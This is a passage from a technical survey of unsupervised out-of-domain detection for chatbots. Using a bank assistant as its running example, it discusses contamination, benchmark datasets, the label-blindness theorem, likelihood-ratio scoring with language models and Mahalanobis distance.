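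The evidence on text is more encouraging, but it covers only low contamination. *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) trained a model to recognise which of several alterations a text had undergone, and used its output as an anomaly score. On collections of news and newsgroup posts, this detector beat rivals trained on clean data even when 10% of its own training data was contaminated. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) reports that performance declines slowly as contamination rises, with a lead of 0.9 points of AUROC over the previous best method at 10%. We can infer little from either result about a log in which 42% of messages are unsupported. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) calls contamination ratios above 40% rare in practice and notes that no dataset in a standard anomaly benchmark exceeds that level, but all three of Haptik's chatbots did.

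Methods that allow for contamination usually need an estimate of the contamination ratio, though a rough one may be enough. The same 2023 study estimated it from 40 labelled examples on two image collections, mostly with acceptable errors. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues, 2024) gave such methods wrong ratios on six benchmarks and found no harm, and sometimes an improvement. The bank can estimate its own ratio by having someone read 100 random logged messages and mark each as supported or not. If 40 are unsupported, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%. With only 400 messages in total, it is simpler to read them all and delete the unsupported ones.

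### Learning from the mixture

A contaminated log also contains useful examples of real customer requests that the system doesn't support. Several methods try to extract these, but treating the whole log as OOD can fail badly. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, used data from Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, to train an intent classifier with an extra objective that rewards it for spreading its probabilities evenly across intents on OOD examples. When they used 20,000 unsorted log messages as those examples, AUROC fell to 33.7%, from 72.7% without the extra objective. That is well below chance, so the classifier tended to rate supported requests as more likely to be OOD than unsupported ones. This was probably because the log contained many supported requests, and the objective taught the classifier to be unsure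 about them.

Zheng and colleagues raised AUROC to 75.9% by using the same log more carefully. They trained a generator to produce messages that resemble those in the log but that a second classifier can't assign to any intent, and used these as the OOD examples. Without the log, the same generator reached 73.8%, so the log added about two points.

More recent methods first sort the mixture. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes SAL, which picks out candidate outliers from unlabelled data and then trains a classifier to separate them from known in-domain examples. Both steps have proven error bounds. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) sorts using medians, because outliers hardly move a median. Adding 100 to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 shifts the mean from 2 to 26.5, but the median only from 2 to 2.5.

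All three methods need labelled in-domain data as well as the mixture, so a builder without labels can't use them as published. The closest substitute for the labelled data is a small set of messages that someone has checked are in-domain, without labelling their intents, to compare with the unsorted log.

### Near and far

Unsupported messages also differ in how closely they resemble supported ones. "How are my sports teams doing" is far OOD for the bank, since it has nothing to do with banking. "Open a joint account" is near OOD, since it comes from the same customers, in the same tone, and uses words that appear in supported requests, but the assistant has no action for it.

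Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, compared near and far OOD queries in banking. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on five labelled examples per intent and flagged messages for which its most likely intent had a low probability. This caught 97% of the far OOD queries and 78% of the near ones. Shared vocabulary only partly explained the gap. They hid the words that a supported and an unsupported intent had most in common, which removed "need", "know", "pay" and "bill" from a question about which day to pay a water bill. The model still assigned the question to the supported intent "bill balance" with 84% confidence.

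Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap. The classifier that scored 72.7% on unsupported commands scored 88.4% on chit-chat and nonsense from the logs. Their example of a hard case is a request to turn on Bluetooth on a phone without it, which follows the same pattern as many supported commands.

Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues call near OOD messages "in-domain out-of-scope" because they use "domain" for a subject such as banking and "scope" for the list of supported intents. Anyone comparing published results should check which kind of message each paper tested.

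### The public test sets

Most of the experiments that matter to a builder without labels use one or more of eight datasets. These datasets differ mainly in where their OOD messages come from.

| Test set | In-domain text | Source of the OOD messages |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 22,500 short queries, 150 intents in 10 subject areas | 1,200 queries that crowd workers wrote |
| ROSTD | About 43,000 requests to an assistant, such as setting reminders | 4,590 sentences that annotators wrote to be OOD |
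| HINT3 | Staff-written messages for three companies' chatbots | Real first messages that fit no intent |
| SNIPS | About 14,500 requests, 7 intents such as "get weather" | Held-out intents |
| StackOverflow | 20,000 question titles, 20 technical topics | Held-out topics |
| SearchSnippets | Snippets of web search results, 8 topics | Two held-out topics |
| BANKING77 | 13,083 customer service queries, 77 intents | None supplied; researchers hold out intents or import queries |
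| SST | Sentences from film reviews | Four unrelated text collections |

Some of the OOD queries in CLINC150, the dataset of Larson and colleagues, came from workers who were asked to write for a particular intent but wrote something that matched none of the dataset's intents. The rest came from prompts on topics that the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt to keep the set varied. As a result, few of the queries are close to any one subject. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found four about banking and none about credit cards. A high score on CLINC150 is therefore weak evidence that a bank's detector would catch an unsupported banking request such as "open a joint account".

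Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) created the ROSTD dataset in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They showed annotators examples of every supported intent and asked for sensible, grammatical sentences that fitted none of them. Two other people then checked each sentence. Examples include "fix a pot of coffee" and "What color goes well with navy blue?" Jin and colleagues explain that detectors score almost perfectly on ROSTD because many in-domain messages with the same intent differ by only a word or two, while the out-of-domain sentences include many opinions and emotional remarks that look nothing like the in-domain messages.

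SNIPS, StackOverflow and SearchSnippets contain no OOD messages, so researchers remove some classes from the training data and relabel their test messages as OOD. For SNIPS and StackOverflow, Jin and colleagues randomly keep enough classes to cover at least 75% of the training messages, and average the results over five random choices. They use the class labels only to make this split. StackOverflow is the hardest of their four datasets, partly because a title of about ten words gives little evidence of whether it concerns, say, Oracle or Apache.

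Holding out classes is a convenient way to get OOD messages, but Larson and colleagues object that these messages come from a few coherent categories, whereas real users ask for all sorts of things. Gangal and colleagues add that the held-out messages aren't genuinely OOD, since someone collected them as supported requests. The method is still useful to the bank because it can produce many near OOD messages.

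BANKING77 is the collection closest to the bank. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with finely divided intents, some of which partly overlap. One covers top-ups that failed, and another covers top-ups that went through and were then reversed. Zhang and colleagues hold out 27 of the 77 intents as near OOD and use CLINC150's queries as far OOD. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treats the rest as unknown. Two papers can therefore report BANKING77 results from quite different tests.

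SST, the Stanford collection of film reviews, is the easiest to interpret. Xu and colleagues mix its test sentences with 500 texts from each of four other sources: newsgroup posts, image captions and two sets of sentences written for reasoning tasks. One of the OOD texts is "a trailer drives down a red brick road". A detector can succeed here by distinguishing reviews from other kinds of text.

CLINC150, StackOverflow and BANKING77 are old collections, but researchers still rely on them. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026), a study of out-of-scope detection, uses all three.

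### One collection, many possible domains

Even a collection that contains no out-of-domain messages doesn't determine where the domain ends. Suppose the bank has 400 messages, all requesting one of the four actions. They fit a domain of exactly those actions, but they fit equally well a wider domain, "everyday requests about a personal account", which includes "open a joint account". A detector built only from the messages gives that request the same score in both cases, so its decision is right for one domain and wrong for the other.

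Zhang and colleagues made near-OOD messages from CLINC150's banking and credit card queries by declaring ten intents unsupported. Among them are checking a balance, making a transfer, freezing an account and reporting a lost card, which are almost exactly what the example bank supports. The same message, "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", is therefore OOD in their test and in-domain at the bank.

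One could reasonably reply that if the 400 messages are a fair sample of supported requests, the absence of joint accounts is evidence that they are unsupported. If joint accounts made up 1% of supported requests, the chance of seeing none in 400 messages would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. With unlimited clean text, a builder could treat any kind of request that never appears as unsupported.

The 400 messages don't show what counts as a different kind of request. They contain nothing about joint accounts, and they may also contain none written entirely in capitals and none that mention a landlord. The absence of joint accounts reflects what the assistant can do, while the other two absences are accidents. A builder can tell them apart by looking at the list of actions, but a detector has to rely on whichever differences its encoder represents, which is how label blindness arises.

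### The label blindness theorem

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that a detector trained without labels must fail under certain conditions. The proof uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when a and b are independent.

An encoder trained without labels needs some other task to learn from, called a surrogate task. Suppose the bank trains one to decide whether two sentences came from the same customer. The theorem's assumptions, applied to this case, are as follows:

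1. Each message x has two independent parts. Part x₁ is the customer's writing style and part x₂ is the request.
2. The answer to the surrogate task, y₁, depends only on x₁.
3. The category that decides whether a message is supported, y₂, depends only on x₂.
4. The encoder's embedding z keeps everything needed for the surrogate task and otherwise compresses as much as possible. Formally, it minimises

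L = I(x₁x₂; z) − β I(z; y₁)

The first term is a charge for all the information that the embedding stores. The second is a reward for information that helps with the surrogate task, and β sets the size of the reward. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck. The conclusion is

I(x₂; z) = 0 and therefore I(y₂; z) = 0

The embedding contains no information about the request, and so none about whether the assistant supports it.

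Suppose style carries one bit of information (formal or casual), the request carries one bit (card or account), the surrogate task needs only the style bit, and β is 2. An embedding that stores nothing has a loss of 0. Storing the style adds 1 to the loss for the stored bit and subtracts 2 because the task needs that bit, for a loss of −1. Storing both adds 2 and still subtracts only 2, for a loss of 0. The best embedding therefore keeps the style and drops the request.

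Training the detector only on supported messages doesn't help. Style and request are independent, so supported and unsupported messages have the same mix of styles. Their embeddings therefore have the same distribution, and no score computed from those embeddings can have an AUROC above 50%.

Real features are seldom perfectly independent, so Yang and colleagues extend the argument with Fano's inequality, an older result that limits how accurate any guess can be. If e is the event of a wrong guess, H_b(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, H(y) is the uncertainty about the category, and |Y| is the number of categories, then

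H_b(e) + P(e) log(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(x; y)

Here x is whatever the detector uses to guess the category. With two equally common categories, "supported" and "unsupported", H(y) is one bit and the logarithm is zero. If the embedding carries 0.1 bits about the category, H_b(e) must be at least 0.9, so at least 32% of the guesses are wrong.

The theorem's weakest assumption is probably compression. Yang and colleagues think it generally holds for deep networks, but a real network has spare capacity and may keep information that its training task didn't require. The theorem guarantees that some category schemes will fail for any encoder that discards information, but it doesn't identify which ones.

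### The adjacent OOD test

Yang and colleagues designed a test they call adjacent OOD detection to see whether real detectors behave this way. They take one collection of images, hold out a random 25% of its classes as OOD, and train on the rest without labels. In-domain and OOD images then overlap as much as possible. For example, an image from each group may show the same face with a different expression. This test is harder than the usual near OOD tests in image research, where the two groups come from different collections.

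The experiments used photographs of seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The main unlabelled method, SimCLR, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. The detector then measures how far a new picture's embedding lies from those of the training pictures. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over three random splits.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
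| Classifier trained with labels, maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, distance to a nearby training example | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Repainting hidden parts of the image and comparing | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |

The unlabelled methods performed close to chance on faces and cars. A network can match two copies of a photograph by recognising the person, without learning anything about their expression. The same SimCLR detector reached 98% or more when the OOD images came from general collections of objects and animals, so an ordinary far OOD benchmark would not have revealed the failure.

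Unlabelled detection did not fail in every test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of ten very different kinds of objects and animals, SimCLR reached 77.6% in the adjacent test, against 85.3% with labels. The label-based classifier wasn't good on any of the three harder collections either, which fits Li and colleagues' argument that labels don't solve the problem.

### How far this carries to text

Yang and colleagues ran no experiments on text. The argument that one collection fits many domains applies fully to text, because it doesn't depend on how the encoder works. The theorem also covers any kind of input, but its independence assumption is less plausible for messages. Many text encoders learn by guessing hidden words. To fill the gap in "please ___ my card", an encoder has to learn something about how freezing, replacing and cancelling differ, and those differences separate intents. Complete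 label blindness therefore seems unlikely for an encoder trained this way, though a surrogate task like the one about matching customers could still cause it.

The held-out tests on SNIPS, StackOverflow and SearchSnippets are effectively adjacent OOD tests, and they suggest that unlabelled detectors only partly recognise adjacent messages. In Jin and colleagues' results on StackOverflow, where labels helped most, the best label-based detector reached an AUROC of 92.0%, about eight points above the best unlabelled one. The gap is considerable, but the unlabelled detector still did far better than chance. A bank would probably see a similar gap, widest for unsupported requests that use the same verbs and nouns as supported ones.

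Jin and colleagues, however, used an encoder already pretrained on large general collections of text, and this is the main objection to applying the theorem to their method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't extend to such pretraining. A general encoder will usually place "open a joint account" and "freeze my card" at different points, so the embedding contains the information the bank needs. But the encoder will also separate "yo kill my plastic asap" from "please freeze my card", and it has no information about which of these two differences matters to the bank.

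Category names supply that missing information. Yang and colleagues tested CLIPN, a model pretrained on pictures with captions, by giving it the names of the in-domain classes and no labelled examples. With its best scoring rule it reached 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, better than the classifier trained with labels. On faces its three rules scored between 44% and 59%. They traced the difference to the captions. Pictures captioned with a car's make and model show that car, but pictures captioned "angry" often show no face, and one shows a fist. Names help when they have the same meaning in the pretraining data as they do for the builder.

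"Freeze a card" and "transfer money" will have appeared many times in a language model's training text, so the bank is in the same position as the cars. A company's internal names for intents can be much less clear. The intents of Haptik's supplement seller, listed in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), include "IMMUNITY", "START_OVER" and "WORK_FROM_HOME", and nobody outside the company could say with confidence which messages belong under them. Even Haptik's annotators, who had the full list of intents, agreed only 73% to 80% of the time, largely because the criteria for some intents were unclear.

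It is therefore worth writing a one-sentence definition of each action before building a detector. The definitions should settle borderline cases, for example by stating that "freeze a card" covers a temporary block but not cancelling or unfreezing the card. Defining four actions takes a few minutes and provides information that no amount of unlabelled text can.

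## Scoring a message by language model likelihood

A builder with unlabelled in-domain text can train a language model on it, then use the model to compute the probability of each new message. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The correct next token is already in the text, so training needs no labels. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to one, so training on the bank's 400 messages raises the probability of similar texts and lowers that of others. A low probability suggests that a message is OOD.

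### From next-word predictions to a message score

The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

These products quickly become tiny, so detectors take their natural logarithms, which turns each product into a sum called the log-likelihood. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

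| Message | Probability of each word in turn | Log-likelihood | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| please freeze my card | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.90 | −4.4 | −1.1 |
| please unfreeze my card | 0.10, 0.02, 0.70, 0.90 | −6.7 | −1.7 |
| please freeze my salmon | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.0001 | −13.5 | −3.4 |

The salmon message starts like a banking request, but its last word makes it stand out clearly. The "unfreeze" message is harder to detect because it differs from a supported message by a single, fairly ordinary word, even though the bank doesn't support unfreezing. Its average is only a little lower, and a supported message with a rare word, such as an unusual card name, could easily have a lower average than that.

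Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-likelihood. The three messages have perplexities of 3.0, 5.3 and 29. A perplexity of 3 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as choosing among three equally likely words.

### Length, blandness and the three scores

Jin and colleagues compare three scores built from these probabilities. Let p_in be the model trained on in-domain text, p_bg a background model that represents text in general, and n the number of tokens. In logarithms, the scores are:

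Length-normalised likelihood: log LN(x) = (1/n) × log p_in(x)

Likelihood ratio: log LR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_bg(x)

Length-normalised ratio: log NLR(x) = (1/n) × (log p_in(x) − log p_bg(x))

All three scores are high for familiar text, the reverse of the scores in the earlier examples, so the detector flags a message when its score is low. The next table shows them for a 12-token request to freeze a card, a 4-token request for a cooking class and the greeting "how are you today". The per-token figures are invented.

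| Message | Tokens | In-domain model, per token | Background model, per token | Raw log-likelihood | log LN | log LR | log NLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a card (in-domain) | 12 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −18 | −1.5 | +24 | +2.0 |
| Cooking class (OOD) | 4 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −12 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| "how are you today" (OOD) | 4 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −5.6 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The raw log-likelihood makes the cooking class message look more familiar than the card request only because it is shorter and has fewer negative numbers to add up. Dividing by length corrects this, giving −1.5 for the card request and −3.0 for the cooking class message.

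The normalised likelihood fails on the greeting, which averages −1.4, slightly better than the card request's −1.5. The greeting consists of common words in a common order, so almost any language model predicts it well, including one trained on banking messages. But on average, the in-domain model makes each token of the card request about 7.4 times (e²) as probable as the background model does, and each token of the greeting only about two-thirds as probable. Both ratios therefore put the greeting well below the card request.

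Theory also supports using a ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that if a builder knew the exact probabilities of in-domain and OOD messages, no score could catch more OOD messages than the ratio of the two at the same rate of false rejection. The OOD probabilities are unknown, so the background model is a guess at them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that using the raw likelihood amounts to guessing that every possible string of text is an equally likely OOD message. Real OOD messages are mostly sensible language, so a model of general text is a better guess. This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection that in-domain text gives information only about supported requests, because the background model adds an assumption about other messages.

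### How the ratio came to dialogue systems

Experiments on images showed the need for a background model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to new examples of the kind it was trained on, contrary to what many researchers expected at the time. They trained a model called Glow on photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one value in the image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs of the familiar kinds needed 3.464 bits per dimension, and house numbers only 2.389. Two other types of model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not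 assign higher likelihood to the photographs of objects and animals.

The researchers attributed the result partly to how much the two sets of images vary. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each of 1,000 numbers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the numbers in an out-of-domain input vary around 0 by half as much, most of them lie close to 0, where the model's density is highest, so the model gives that input a higher likelihood than almost any of its training examples. Bland messages are roughly the text equivalent of such an input.

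Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem in DNA and proposed the likelihood ratio as a remedy. They trained a model to predict the next letter in sequences from ten known classes of bacteria, then tested it on classes discovered later. The likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 62.6%. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a class is known.

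Their solution treats an input as two independent parts, a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S. In text, the background might be common words such as "the" and "please". The log ratio then splits in two:

log LR(x) = [log p_in(x_B) − log p_bg(x_B)] + [log p_in(x_S) − log p_bg(x_S)]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and the score depends only on the meaningful part. For example, suppose the message is "can you please freeze my card". If "can you please" has a log-likelihood of −4 under both models, it cancels. If "freeze my card" has a log-likelihood of −3 under the in-domain model and −9 under the background model, the log ratio is +6, all of it from the words that express the request.

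To get a background model, Ren and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on the same DNA after randomly changing some of the letters, typically 10% to 20%. The changes destroy the distinctive patterns but leave the general statistics roughly intact. The ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%, compared with 69.7% for the best detector that used class labels. On the photographs and house numbers, the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%.

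Gangal and colleagues adapted the idea to messages for a voice assistant. They trained the background model on in-domain messages in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one, so "please freeze my card" might become "please Tuesday my loud". They tried drawing the replacement words with equal probability, in proportion to each word's frequency, and in proportion to the square root of its frequency. Without labels, the square-root version raised the AUROC from 95.4% to 96.4% on ROSTD and from 81.7% to 92.7% on SNIPS. On SNIPS, drawing words in proportion to their frequency did better, at 94.0%.

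### What the scrambled text was doing

Gangal and colleagues compared their ratio with the raw likelihood, which a message's length strongly affects. The background model may therefore have produced the gain on SNIPS only by correcting for length, which would weaken the gain as evidence for the argument about background and meaning. Jin and colleagues tested this possibility.

A model trained on scrambled text cannot learn much grammar, because half the words are random. It therefore gives each token about the same log-likelihood regardless of content, so a message's total log-likelihood depends mostly on its length. On the Stack Overflow titles, the correlation between the scrambled model's log-likelihood and sentence length was −0.945, where −1 is a perfect negative linear relationship. On the other three datasets, it was between −0.785 and −0.950.

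If the background model gives every token a log-likelihood of about −c, taking the likelihood ratio adds about c per token to the in-domain log-likelihood. For in-domain text, this cancels the effect of length only if the in-domain model's typical log-likelihood per token is also about −c. Dividing by the number of tokens does not require this match. On the Stack Overflow titles, the ratio still had a correlation of −0.570 with length, compared with 0.044 for the normalised likelihood.

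Results were mixed when both scores used small LSTMs. Dividing by length was better on ROSTD (98.8% against 96.8%) and Stack Overflow (72.4% against 70.0%), while the scrambled background model was better by about a point on SNIPS and by less than half a point on SearchSnippets. The second model is hard to justify for so little benefit, and the results cast doubt on the idea that scrambling isolates the meaningful words.

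### Results with GPT-2

Jin and colleagues then used GPT-2 Medium, a general-purpose language model with about 345 million parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on the in-domain text and used another, unchanged, as the background model. The table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets. For comparison, the first column shows the LSTM version with the scrambled background.

| Test set | Scrambled background | LN | LR | NLR |
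|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.8% (13.5%) | 98.9% (4.7%) | 99.2% (3.4%) | 99.3% (3.0%) |
| SNIPS | 93.4% (28.3%) | 93.7% (25.4%) | 95.3% (21.8%) | 94.4% (25.7%) |
| StackOverflow | 70.0% (77.7%) | 77.8% (69.1%) | 79.8% (61.6%) | 78.5% (65.3%) |
| SearchSnippets | 82.1% (61.8%) | 82.4% (60.1%) | 80.3% (60.7%) | 82.7% (59.2%) |

They conclude that plain GPT-2 is a better background than a model of scrambled text. The first column alone can't establish that, because it also uses a weaker in-domain model. A fairer check is how much each background adds to the normalised likelihood of the same type of network. On the Stack Overflow titles, the scrambled background lowered the score by 2.5 points, while plain GPT-2 raised it by 2.0. Plain GPT-2 also added more on ROSTD and SNIPS, but on SearchSnippets the unnormalised ratio lost 2.1 points. The conclusion is probably right, though the advantage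 is modest.

No score is best in every case, and the differences among the three GPT-2 columns are mostly smaller than the variation between random choices of held-out classes, which on SNIPS gave a standard deviation of more than two points. The normalised likelihood is therefore a reasonable starting point, since it needs only one model. Dividing the ratio by length helps only sometimes, and Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the background model has already removed much of the effect of length.

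The detector did poorly on the two harder datasets, where FPR@95 was around 60% or more whichever score it used. A method that adapts an encoder by clustering the messages beat the best likelihood score on all four datasets.

### Why an unusual style looks OOD

The likelihood a language model assigns to a message depends on every word, including the greeting, the slang and the spelling mistakes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) measured the effect on detection by comparing the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the confidence of a classifier trained on labels.

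Perplexity did badly when the OOD texts belonged to new categories from the same source. The researchers trained both detectors on the five most common categories of a news collection and tested them on the other 36. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 60.2%, compared with 78.9% for the classifier's confidence. On Wikipedia entries split in a similar way, the figures were 75.4% and 88.8%.

When the source changed but the categories stayed the same, perplexity detected the change better than the classifier's confidence in all but one comparison. It separated short film-review sentences from business reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, against 57.5% for confidence. But perplexity was flagging texts that the classifier could handle, since it correctly sorted 94.4% of the business reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews into positive and negative.

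At the bank, a likelihood score will therefore tend to reject "yo kill my plastic asap" and accept "open a joint account", the reverse of what the builder wants. The likelihood ratio may not help, because the general-text model was probably trained on more slang than the bank's model, which makes the customer's message look even more out-of-domain. Adding real customer messages to the training text is a more direct fix.

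Repetition can also distort the score, because language models assign high probability to text that repeats itself. After a few repeats, the next word is easy to guess. An irrelevant sentence pasted five times could therefore get a higher average likelihood than the same sentence sent once.

### Comparing a large model with its fine-tuned version

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (not the group that studied near OOD banking queries) later tested the ratio with much larger models. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters on in-domain text and used the original base models as background models. Their score is the base model's probability for a message divided by the fine-tuned model's, so a high score indicates an out-of-domain message. They also reran earlier methods on the same data splits. The figures are AUROCs, and the Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters.

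| Detector | In-domain labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, raw likelihood | No | 96.0% | 91.2% | 82.1% |
| Jin and colleagues' clustering method | No | 99.0% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Llama 2, ratio to base model | No | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, labelled intents | Yes | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The ratio now beats the clustering method, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found with GPT-2. On SNIPS, it also beats the detector that uses labels. The researchers attribute the change to the models' size, and the comparison with GPT-2 supports this. But going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference, and on CLINC150 the larger model was very slightly worse.

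On CLINC150, the ratio's FPR@95 was 38%, compared with 9% for the detector with labels, which should worry a bank. The researchers suggest that labels help more on this dataset because it has 150 intents, far more than the other two.

The same experiments show that length can badly distort the raw likelihood. With long newsgroup posts as the in-domain text and short film-review sentences as OOD, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8%, compared with 100% for the ratio. Almost every review sentence had a higher raw likelihood than almost every newsgroup post.

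The ratio had trouble with text that isn't normal language. On a collection of text messages, the raw likelihood separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 86.6% for the ratio. Spammers misspell words deliberately to get past filters, and the base model also gives such text a low probability. The ratio then depends on small differences between two models that both predict the text badly. For a chatbot that receives keyboard mashing or pasted codes, it may be worth flagging a message if either the ratio or the normalised likelihood looks abnormal.

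The other was short questions. The researchers took a Llama 2 model that others had fine-tuned on mathematics problems and tried to use the ratio to separate such problems from general-knowledge questions. The AUROC was 21%, far worse than guessing. They think short questions contain too little information. Another possible reason is that a model trained to answer questions may not have learned to predict them. A bank with a fine-tuned chatbot shouldn't assume the chatbot can serve as its in-domain model, and would do better to fine-tune a separate model on customers' messages.

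### Scoring the reply instead of the message

To get around this problem, the researchers let the fine-tuned model answer and applied the ratio to the answer. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model divided 30 states by 50, worked out a percentage and answered 30. Such an answer is easier to recognise as out of place than the question was. Scoring the answer raised the AUROC on general-knowledge questions from 25% to 91% for a model fine-tuned on law, but only from 21% to 64% for the mathematics model.

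Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, also score replies, with the aim of keeping a chatbot on topic when a user is trying to trick it. Their system works as follows:

1. A capable general model L writes a reply y to the customer's message x.
2. A small model G, trained only on in-domain text, gives the reply a probability without seeing the message.
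3. If log(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most k times the number of tokens in the reply, the system sends it.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

G does not take the customer's message as input, so the customer's wording cannot change the probability G gives to a reply. With logarithms in base 2, the system's probability of sending a particular reply y of N tokens is at most 2^(kN) × T × G(y), whatever the customer types. An off-topic reply has a tiny G(y), so its limit can be very low. The guarantee applies to each reply separately. Limiting the overall chance of an off-topic reply would require adding up the limits for all such replies.

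Their explanation of why the threshold must grow with length applies to messages as well. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, and G gives 0.05 to in-domain tokens and 0.01 to OOD ones. The ratio is then 2 per token for in-domain text and 10 for OOD text. The natural logs of these ratios sum to 6.9 for a ten-token in-domain reply and 4.6 for a two-token OOD reply, so the sum wrongly ranks the in-domain reply as more out-of-domain. The per-token averages, 0.7 and 2.3, rank the replies correctly.

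Message length did not cause this problem in the bank's table, because the log ratio was positive for the in-domain message and negative for the OOD ones, and extra tokens only push such values further apart. Normalising for length therefore matters most when both kinds of message have log ratios of the same sign, as they do when the in-domain model is much weaker than the background model.

### What it costs to run

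Scoring a message takes less compute than generating a reply. The model processes the message once and returns the probability of each token, which standard software already computes during training. To compute the ratio, the background model must also process the message.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) calls ratios between base and fine-tuned models "computationally prohibitive" for a filter that screens all of a large language model's traffic, where the extra work adds up. A bank's chatbot would need much less computation because its messages are short, if they resemble those in ROSTD and SNIPS, which average about seven words. Memory is the larger constraint. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, some 20 times as much as GPT-2 Medium.

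The bank can avoid storing two full models by fine-tuning with LoRA, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so one model can compute the in-domain probability with the additional weights switched on and the background probability with them off.

*Trust the Typical* also objects that the ratio assumes the base model covers every kind of anomaly, an assumption that fails in the spam result. The ratio is still used, however. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among the methods for detecting OOD text with large models and reports that fine-tuning on in-domain data can improve detection.

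A model with billions of parameters can also come close to memorising a collection as small as 400 messages. It will then give those messages much higher probabilities than it gives to new messages asking for the same things, so a threshold based on the training messages would reject many ordinary customers' messages. The bank should keep some messages out of training, using one part to decide when to stop training and another to set the threshold.

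## Scoring a message by distance from known text

Unlabelled messages also support a second kind of score, which compares embeddings instead of word probabilities. A pretrained encoder tends to place texts with similar meanings close together. Supported requests should therefore form a cloud, and unsupported ones should land outside it. Detectors built on this idea work in three steps:

1. Run every in-domain message through the encoder and store its embedding.
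2. Describe the cloud that the stored embeddings form.
3. Embed each new message and score it by how far outside the cloud it lies.

No step needs labels, and the encoder can be much smaller than the multibillion-parameter language models that gave the best likelihood scores. Detectors differ mainly in how they describe the embeddings of the known text.

### Measuring distance in units of spread

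The simplest description is a single Gaussian. For n in-domain embeddings z₁ to zₙ, it consists of a mean and a covariance matrix:

μ = (1/n) × the sum of zᵢ

Σ = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

score(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the per-class score of Lee and colleagues with all the messages in one class. Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance.

In an invented example, each embedding has only two numbers, and the bank's messages centre on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. If the two numbers vary independently, a message with embedding (z₁, z₂) has a score of (z₁/2)² + (z₂/0.5)².

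| New message | Plain distance from the centre | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |

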